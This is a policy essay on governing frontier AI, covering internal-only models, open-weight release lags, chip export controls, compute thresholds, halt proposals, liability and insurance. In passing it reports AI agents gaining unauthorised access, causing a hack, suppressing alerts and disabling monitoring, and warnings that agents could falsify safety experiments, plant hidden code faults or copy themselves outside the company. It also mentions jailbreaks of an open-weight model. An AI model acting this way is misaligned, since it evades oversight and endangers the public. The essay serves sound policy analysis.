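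OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, unauthorised access by their models, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's models had accidentally received internet access. Pausing a dangerous test is reasonable, but it leaves the company knowing less about the model, which makes the release riskier if the company keeps to its release date.

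The attack caused little damage, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the whole internet. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, and one incident can't establish it. But Amodei also applies the warning to Anthropic, and thinks every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Amodei's proposals include embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with ongoing, employee-like access.

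### Keeping a model inside the company

If a model seems too dangerous to release, the company can still use it internally. On 24 November 2026 Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

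The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents doing a company's research could falsify safety experiments, put hidden faults in its code, use its computers for unapproved work, or copy themselves to computers outside the company. Spies could also steal the model. Governments might notice these problems late, because at the time the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend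 that developers quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks from internal systems, and suggest that governments could arrange continuous testing of those systems.

A release ban also does less to change a developer's motives if the developer can still use the model internally. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff use it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. An unreleased model can still help a company build its next one. Amodei writes that this process, recursive self-improvement, has sped up AI progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. A company could therefore fully obey a release ban while extending its lead over the public and the regulator.

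For this reason, a threshold for internal use should depend on what the model does inside the company. Clymer and colleagues propose one such measure, which counts most internal research as automated once losing the company's AI agents would hurt its software work more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. A company could make this estimate long before it had a product to announce.

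### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it within a day, but once the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own computers. The developer can't close those users' accounts, force an update or find every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques did not work on the protected models of Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. Even excellent safeguards would not have solved the problem, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

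A power to withdraw models after release is therefore almost useless for open-weight models. Regulators have to decide before the weights are published, which is the best argument for licensing open-weight models even if closed models need only supervision after release.

Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability before they publish a model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, deliberately reduced the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro to write working cyberattacks (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still found that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot's changes may have reduced the danger somewhat, but the model is still a very capable hacking tool that anyone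 can download.

### How much time withholding buys

If one company withholds a capability, an open-weight model will probably offer it later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months (93 days) earlier. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162).

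Both estimates overstate how long these open models took to arrive. They include all the time up to the day of the comparison, so they grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. A defender needs to know how long after the closed model's release equally capable weights became public.

| Comparison | Lag on the day of the estimate | Gap when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 93 days | 64 days |
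| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | About 4–5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | – | About 5 months |

The last two gaps are rough estimates based on the months the models came out. They suggest that withholding a general capability might gain two or three months, and withholding a cyber capability perhaps four to seven.

Suppose a company withholds a model from general release and immediately gives it to defenders, who need four months to fix the most important software. If attackers have an equivalent model after 64 days, the defenders are about halfway through. If attackers take five months, the defenders finish a month early, but they would finish more than a week late if they had to wait six weeks for access. A restricted release is therefore worth much more when the developer has chosen its partners in advance. Where protection takes years, as it might against a new pathogen, five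 months makes little difference.

Finished software repairs may still reach users too late. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could use published repairs to attack a popular browser before users had received them. Software makers can deliver repairs faster, which would make any given delay in releasing an AI system more valuable.

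These estimates are uncertain for several reasons:

- They start from public releases. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lag behind the best internal systems is probably longer.
- The result depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Open models may be better prepared for questions that their developers can see.
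- The lag changes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average estimates of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Some of the cyber scores also come from only a few tests.
- Past lags followed real releases. Followers can study a released model and train on its answers, so withholding a model might slow them down.
- Another closed developer may release the capability first. Its model would probably have safeguards, but the original developer's decision would buy less time than the open-weight lag suggests.

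None of the estimates measures the ability to cause a catastrophe. An open model could be six months behind on average but much closer in a skill needed to cause one.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have advantages. A hospital or government can run one without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. Users pay only for computing power, and no company can change the model or shut it down. Researchers can study the weights directly, including for safety research. Clymer and colleagues add that spreading AI could strengthen defences against misuse and reduce the concentration of power. The argument about concentration of power becomes stronger if frontier companies keep their best models for themselves.

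Restricting closed models still has value if it creates a delay of a few months and defenders use it. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting these models no longer achieves much, which is convincing about permanent restrictions.

Others doubt that open release is as dangerous as its critics expect. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been released by accident. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Then a wave of critical software vulnerabilities became public, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert points out that finding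 a vulnerability is only one step in an attack and that defenders are working hard on repairs.

So far the evidence supports Lambert on catastrophe, but it covers only two or three months with one model. It also concerns cyberattacks, where defenders can repair software after a mistake. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen could do its worst damage the first time someone used it successfully, so waiting to see what happens would be much harder to justify.

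A licensing rule that covers only models above a specific danger threshold could preserve most of the benefits. Alaga and Schuett oppose publishing the weights of frontier models but think openness is often valuable for the vast majority of other models. But because older models can remain dangerous, the threshold has to depend on a model's capabilities rather than its rank among other models.

Such a rule would also have to apply to the developers who publish the strongest weights. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out on 1 December, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind. If the United States had banned every American open-weight release this autumn, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi, the better model.

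## Limiting chips and computing power

A government that cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model may still be able to limit the computing power, or compute, that the company needs to train its next one. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Limiting chips therefore works best before training is finished.

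### Why compute is the usual target

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm for almost nothing and send it abroad in seconds. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why they are easier to control.

Large groups of chips can be detected because they fill data centres that use a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform, whereas there is no agreed unit for the quality of an algorithm. The chip industry is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia dominates chip design, and TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, dominates production of the most advanced chips. Even AI Frontiers'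 *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which opposes treating chips like uranium, accepts that the industry is concentrated for now.

A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, so American officials could learn where most of the world's AI compute is by asking them. Mantell and Stewart report that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

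The amount of compute a model uses is a poor guide to some dangers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow model, such as one built for a military task, may be dangerous even if it needs few chips. A government worried about such models has to test what they can do.

### From the factory to the training run

A government can intervene at several points between the making of a chip and its use in training.

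A government can limit how many advanced chips companies make, or restrict sales of the machines that make them. The United States already restricts sales of chip-making equipment to China, but these restrictions limit where factories can be built, not how many chips the world produces. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them.

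A government can keep a registry of who owns each chip, starting at the point of sale. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to American rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database. Such records need not make a product expensive, since a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs only about $14. Unlike a pill, which is used once, a chip works for years and can be resold, so a chip registry would also have to record every later sale and move.

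At the border, a government can require a licence for exports. This is the instrument that the United States uses most.

Once the chips are in a data centre, a government can require reports of large training runs, as the EU does above 10^25 operations. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, as well as the developers themselves, could report these runs. A developer renting computers could then hide a large run only if the cloud company also failed to report it. Reporting doesn't prevent a dangerous run, but it can help a regulator decide which runs to investigate.

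The strictest tool is a compute cap, a legal or physical limit on the size of training runs. For example, a manufacturer could build chips so that only a small number can exchange data at high speed, which would make a very large run impractically slow. Another design would require several parties to approve a risky run before the chips could carry it out. Sastry and colleagues discuss these ideas but don't endorse them all, and they disagree about which are desirable. Some of the technology still needs basic research.

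### What American controls now cover

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed its policy several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. Officials had previously refused licences by default for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, the buyer has to screen anyone who will use them remotely, and shipments of a product to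 China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American users.

The bureau's stated aim is to maintain American technological superiority. The conditions fit that aim because they protect American buyers from shortages and keep China's supply smaller. But they don't limit what an American company may train, so even perfect enforcement would leave most of the world's AI compute with no limit on its use.

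Later in the year the government tightened the controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, clarified that exporters need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a branch elsewhere. In November the government issued a rule on rented computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

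The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main parts:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes.
- Data centres that already provide such services must obtain a licence within 90 days.
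- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for many American companies operating there.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, including its controls on exporting the weights of some models.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, so the new threshold equals at least 571 of them. With 8-bit operations, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. A developer using 40 per cent of that speed could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in a year, nearly twice the EU's threshold for the most capable models and about a fifth of California's.

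A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough compute for a substantial model without triggering this part of the rule. The rule combines the compute of data centres that share work as one system, but counts separate data centres individually. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether those sites count as one system, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

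### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. These are different problems, because a data centre's owner can cut off a remote user, while a smuggled chip may have no formal record. Because the estimate combines them, it doesn't show how much of China's compute came from breaking the law.

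Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows how hard it can be to tell renting chips to Chinese customers from smuggling them into China. Grunewald writes that the company spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese customers such as Alibaba, and that it may also have smuggled some chips into China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the claim remains unproven. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company says that six months of inspections and reviews by the US Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia also calls the claims "debunked". But the US investigation, which began in late 2024, later passed to the Justice Department, and Singapore is investigating Megaspeed over alleged fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

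Other evidence of leaks doesn't depend on Megaspeed. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that chips reached institutions that weren't supposed to be able to buy them. The purchase records show that the controls failed at least once, but not how often.

How much leakage a government can tolerate depends on what the control is for. A control that stops half the chips may still keep China's total compute below America's, but a control meant to prevent anyone from training a particular dangerous model fails once enough chips for one training run get through. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months behind the best closed models, which suggests that the present controls haven't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier.

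### How a fixed threshold weakens

Laws that refer to compute use it as a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure. The proxy becomes less accurate over time because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes *C* ÷ *r*^*t* operations after *t* years. The requirement reaches a threshold *T* when

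*t* = log(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ log(*r*).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data. California's threshold is 10^26, so *C* ÷ *T* is 9.4. At the slowest rate, a developer could match Astra without exceeding that threshold in about two years (log(9.4) ÷ log(3)). The table shows how soon this could happen under the Californian and European thresholds, and how far California would have to lower its threshold to keep covering the same capabilities.

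| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^26 operations are enough | Time until 10^25 are enough | What a threshold of 10^26 must become after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months | 50 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

So if algorithms improve at the fastest rate, a new company could build a model as capable as Astra and fall outside California's act by about the spring of 2027. At the slowest rate, this could happen by about the autumn of 2028. California requires an annual review of the definitions, which might be frequent enough at the slowest rate, but at the fastest the threshold could become obsolete between reviews.

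These dates are rough. The figure for Astra's compute is an estimate, and the database it comes from has no figure for about half of its notable models. Progress may also be faster for some abilities than for others, so a law aimed at biological weapons needs an estimate specific to biology. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, without adding to its training compute.

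A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, since the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Companies will reasonably ask legislators to raise the threshold so that ordinary products avoid the paperwork. But raising it would exempt more of the models that have become dangerous at lower levels of compute. The EU can partly solve this problem by designating models below its threshold, provided that officials learn about them in time.

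### More compute every quarter

The supply of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip led a surge in sales after ChatGPT's success. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, appear in the figures.

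At that rate, quarterly sales in three years would contain nearly 16 times as much computing power as they do now. A leak of 1 per cent would then involve as much computing power as a leak of nearly 16 per cent today, so controls would have to reduce the share that leaks every year to keep the amount of missing computing power constant.

Better algorithms add to the problem. If a given model needs a third as much compute to train each year as it did the year before, and chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the number of such models that the chips sold in one quarter could train grows 7.5-fold a year, even at the slowest of Barnett's rates.

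Rapid growth helps a regulator in one way, because old chips soon become a small part of the total. If the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, then after one year a registry covering only new chips would include 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold, and after two years 84 per cent. The registry would therefore be worth starting even if nobody could find the chips already in use. But the remaining 16 per cent could still be used to train dangerous models, especially as algorithms improved.

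Counting operations also understates how much chips can do when running a trained model. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A registry that recorded only operations per second would leave out much of that increase.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI later if they decided it was necessary. He describes a system of control and examines what would break it. Under this system, countries would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but small groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. They would also check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

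Barnett lists 15 ways this could become harder or impossible, and judges five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new methods that need much less compute, and the development, release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

The first threat to such a system is the spread of hardware. Most AI compute is in a few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Inspectors could account for 95 per cent of all chips and still miss enough for a large training run. Governments may add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to let inspectors into military data centres.

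Distributed training, in which many small groups of chips in different places train the same model over the internet, could make scattered chips more dangerous. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on how to do this efficiently. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies, but accepts that a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' search.

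Better algorithms could eventually allow even one small group of chips to train a model like Astra. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, has drafted a treaty that would regulate groups of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s. If each of 16 chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could perform about 2 × 10^23 in a year. Training Astra took almost 5,000 times as many. If algorithms improved 3-fold each year, then after about eight years 16 chips could train a model like Astra in one year. If they improved 60-fold each year, this would take about two years of progress. These rates might not last that long, particularly if governments restricted research, but the calculation shows why Barnett wants restrictions on research as well as chips.

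Automated AI research makes those restrictions harder to enforce. The people who can advance the frontier are still few enough for governments to interview them or notice if they disappear into a secret programme. A model that can do their work needs only chips to run on, so countries would have to monitor the everyday use of AI as well as its training. Ordering the company that built the model to delete it wouldn't solve the problem, because training normally produces many copies, the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a country can't reliably prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

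Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if all it can do is substantially help build a harmful one. The internal models that Amodei credits with speeding up AI research may already meet that definition. If they do, the easiest period for restraint has passed.

But Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict a model's abilities before training it, or measure whether a system could begin dangerous self-improvement. Barnett concludes that governments should act early by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring technology, requiring reports from developers and starting talks between the United States and China.

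The paper provides good evidence that restraint is getting harder, but much less about how soon it would become impossible, and it gives no date or probability. The case for acting now therefore depends on the precautions imposing little burden. Barnett says the burden would be relatively small but doesn't estimate it, and it probably differs a great deal between precautions. Recording who owns new chips should add little. Limiting small buyers' direct purchases, which Barnett also suggests, would make many universities and companies depend on a few cloud providers.

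### Krueger's case for a bright line

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that stopping AI would reduce the risk to an acceptable level more easily than regulating it. By "stopping", Krueger means an international treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI compute, including the advanced chips and the factories that make them. Many people who fear AI think instead that stopping it is unrealistic and that governments should regulate it.

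Krueger compares two agreements between the United States and China. One allows AI development to continue in authorised directions, and the other removes the means of building AI. He thinks the first is harder to keep, for three reasons.

Inspectors would have to find the chips and know what they were being used for. While factories keep producing chips, shipments can go missing, and each loss raises the suspicion that the other side took them. The two countries could ban further training and allow only existing models, roughly as Barnett proposes. But an existing model can still help design better tools and methods, and a user can break a forbidden task into permitted pieces.

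The countries would also have to agree on which uses were safe. No set of tests can currently show that an AI system won't escape human control, and developers can design a system to pass a particular test. Each country would have reason to favour tests that suited its own systems.

Finally, a country could break the agreement quickly. Training a more powerful model might take months, and adapting an existing one might take days. Rivals would have little time to respond, which could push them to use force. If the factories no longer existed, the country would need to rebuild them first, and the others would probably have years to negotiate.

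The point about time is the most convincing, because even if inspectors are good at their work, detecting a breach is of little use when it is too late to respond. The argument about bright lines is weaker on its own. The Biological Weapons Convention drew a very clear line, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. Krueger's treaty would be easier to police mainly because chip factories and large data centres are much harder to hide than a biological laboratory.

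Dismantling would also make hiding chips much more rewarding. Epoch AI has estimated that one Amazon data centre built for Anthropic has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. A secret stock of 100,000 H100s would have about a seventh of that site's computing power today, but in a world that had destroyed its AI chips, it might be the most powerful AI facility anywhere. Krueger would reply that its owner could not easily replace or add to the chips. Whether that is enough depends on how much a hidden project could achieve through better algorithms alone.

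Krueger deliberately sets politics aside, arguing that people should first work out what ought to happen and then try to achieve it. This limits the argument, because a treaty that is easy to police may still be almost impossible to adopt, and someone could consistently prefer regulation for that reason. One reader of the essay replied that mandatory safety standards could be in place in time, while support for a halt was far from ready. The reader also thought a halt would push development towards secret projects and rogue actors, whereas testing would keep it in companies that regulators can see.

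Krueger doesn't oppose other kinds of regulation, and argues that a halt would let each country regulate according to its own values without worrying that caution would leave it behind. Krueger's argument and the race models both imply that national rules are difficult to sustain while a rival is free to continue.

### Why chips are not uranium

Supporters of compute controls often compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, although restricting chips affects far more harmless activity. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy.

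Sastry and colleagues would reduce this problem by exempting small amounts of AI compute and all computing unrelated to AI. That would spare phones, laptops and most laboratories, but not the large data centres that run AI for hospitals and businesses. Barnett's system would let those data centres keep running existing models, but Krueger's treaty would close them, so the objection about civilian uses applies much more strongly to the treaty.

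Chips also differ from uranium in that a bomb contains its enriched uranium, while a trained model doesn't contain the chips that trained it. A country that hands over its enriched uranium can't make a bomb, but if inspectors removed 99 per cent of a developer's chips the day after training finished, the developer could still run the model on the rest.

AI Frontiers adds that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. A country that secretly kept a few per cent more chips than a treaty allows might therefore gain a small but real benefit, whereas a few per cent of the material for a bomb would be almost useless. An exception would be a system so powerful that its first owner gained a lasting advantage, which AI Frontiers considers possible but unproven.

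The most serious objection to export controls is that they give a rival a reason to make its own chips. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to replicate the technology eventually, and describes controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up. Grunewald estimates that four years after the first controls, China still relied on smuggled and rented chips for almost half its AI compute. If that is right, the controls are still gaining time, because China probably wouldn't rely on those chips if its own factories could supply all it needed. Selling China more chips would weaken its reason to build factories, but would also give Chinese developers more compute immediately.

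This problem affects one country's export controls more than a cap that both countries accept. Under a joint cap, making its own chips would not let China train larger models, because the limit would apply whoever made the chips. But if American controls first lead China to build a complete chip industry, inspectors for a later joint cap would have to watch two supply chains, and Washington could no longer cut off China's supply of chips.

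## Reducing the commercial pressure to move fast

Limiting chips makes large training runs harder, but companies still have the same reasons to want them. Many of those reasons are commercial, because the developer with the best model tends to attract customers, investors and staff. Governments could make a lead less valuable or make rushing more expensive. The tools are familiar from other industries, but governments have little experience using them on frontier AI.

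### Where the pressure comes from

It helps to find out which pressure is making companies hurry before choosing a measure. A tax on profits, for example, would do little to slow a company that hurries because its best engineers might leave for a faster rival.

| Pressure | Sign that it is driving speed |
|---|---|
| Revenue | The company shortens testing or brings a release forward after a weak quarter |
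| Investors | The share price falls on news of a safety delay, and the company then cuts the delay short |
| Recruitment | Researchers who leave name a rival's stronger models as the reason, and the company speeds up training to keep the rest |
| Customers | Large customers switch within weeks of a rival's release |
| Fear of losing the lead | The company weakens a safety commitment and cites its competitors |

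The clearest evidence concerns companies' fear of losing the lead. Anthropic's safety policy once contained a commitment that could have stopped a release. In February 2026 the company replaced it with goals that it publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also argued that one company pausing does not make the world safer if the others keep moving fast.

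Revenue seems to follow the quality of a company's models. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) still considers this poor growth and attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' in practical use. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. That is nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to grow quickly to pay for it.

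Investors have had less time to show their influence, because Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts might mark Anthropic down as slow if OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot, even if Anthropic was right to wait. Shareholders could not easily replace the managers, because the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

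Customers may put less pressure on AI companies to move fast than the frequent changes in benchmark rankings suggest. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months but expects switching costs to last longer, because businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems. The pressure is probably strongest where companies compete for customers who have not yet chosen a supplier.

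### Liability for harm

A developer that hurries keeps the gains from speed, while outsiders bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Liability makes the developer pay for part of that harm. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack follows this reasoning. The California Attorney General's Office objected in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) to the public having to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Attorney General Bonta also accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

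*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, which OpenAI takes in every three minutes. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion, or about three weeks of revenue. How the court counts violations may therefore determine whether the fine affects the company's plans.

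*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. This remedy addresses the motive to rush, because it takes away whatever the company gained by rushing. But OpenAI is losing money, and it would be hard to work out how much of its revenue came from careless testing. An order to change how the company tests its models might cost it more than giving up those profits, especially if it delayed the next model.

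OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. This may be a poor legal defence, but it is a fair point about incentives, since rivals gain if only OpenAI has to slow down. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has put pressure on several companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic acknowledged that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs models. It is too early to tell whether the inquiry has changed any company's pace.

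Liability can also discourage companies from disclosing problems. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another company's lawyers might conclude it is safer to investigate less or write less down. A duty to report incidents, with a serious penalty for failing to report, would reduce that temptation.

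Some executives may regard a corporate fine as a cost of doing business. In a suit against OpenAI filed in June, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to the state's residents. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users rather than a catastrophe, but personal liability could also apply to a reckless training run.

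Liability is limited for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay at most 15 per cent of it, and a start-up worth $5 billion could pay 0.05 per cent. The start-up might take risks that a larger company would avoid, although it would find an ordinary lawsuit harder to survive. And if the catastrophe were a lasting loss of human control, there might be no working court to hear the claim. Liability for near misses avoids this problem because the company still exists and can pay. The Hugging Face hack was a near miss, so a judgment against OpenAI could matter even though the hack did little damage.

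### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong. If the law required every frontier developer to carry insurance, and insurers charged more for dangerous practices, a developer that rushed would immediately face a higher premium. Insurers would also have their own reasons to inspect a developer's tests.

This may not work for catastrophes. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover one. A legislature could require coverage up to a limit that insurers can bear, but the premium would reflect only the damage below that limit.

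Suppose the law required developers to carry $50 billion of insurance, and rushing raised the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. A premium equal to the expected claim would rise from $50 million to $250 million. The extra $200 million is little more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to estimate those chances from. If they charged every developer the same premium, none would save money by being careful.

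American nuclear law offers a partial model. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that coverage, all operators contribute to a common fund. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar fund for AI might lead developers to press a careless rival to improve. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, and frontier developers would presumably ask for a cap too. With a cap, they would not have to pay the full cost of the worst outcomes.

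Compulsory insurance could also entrench the largest companies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. If the law accepted such reserves instead of a policy, Anthropic could insure itself, while a newcomer would have to buy a policy from an insurer that knew nothing about it.

### Taxes and shared profits

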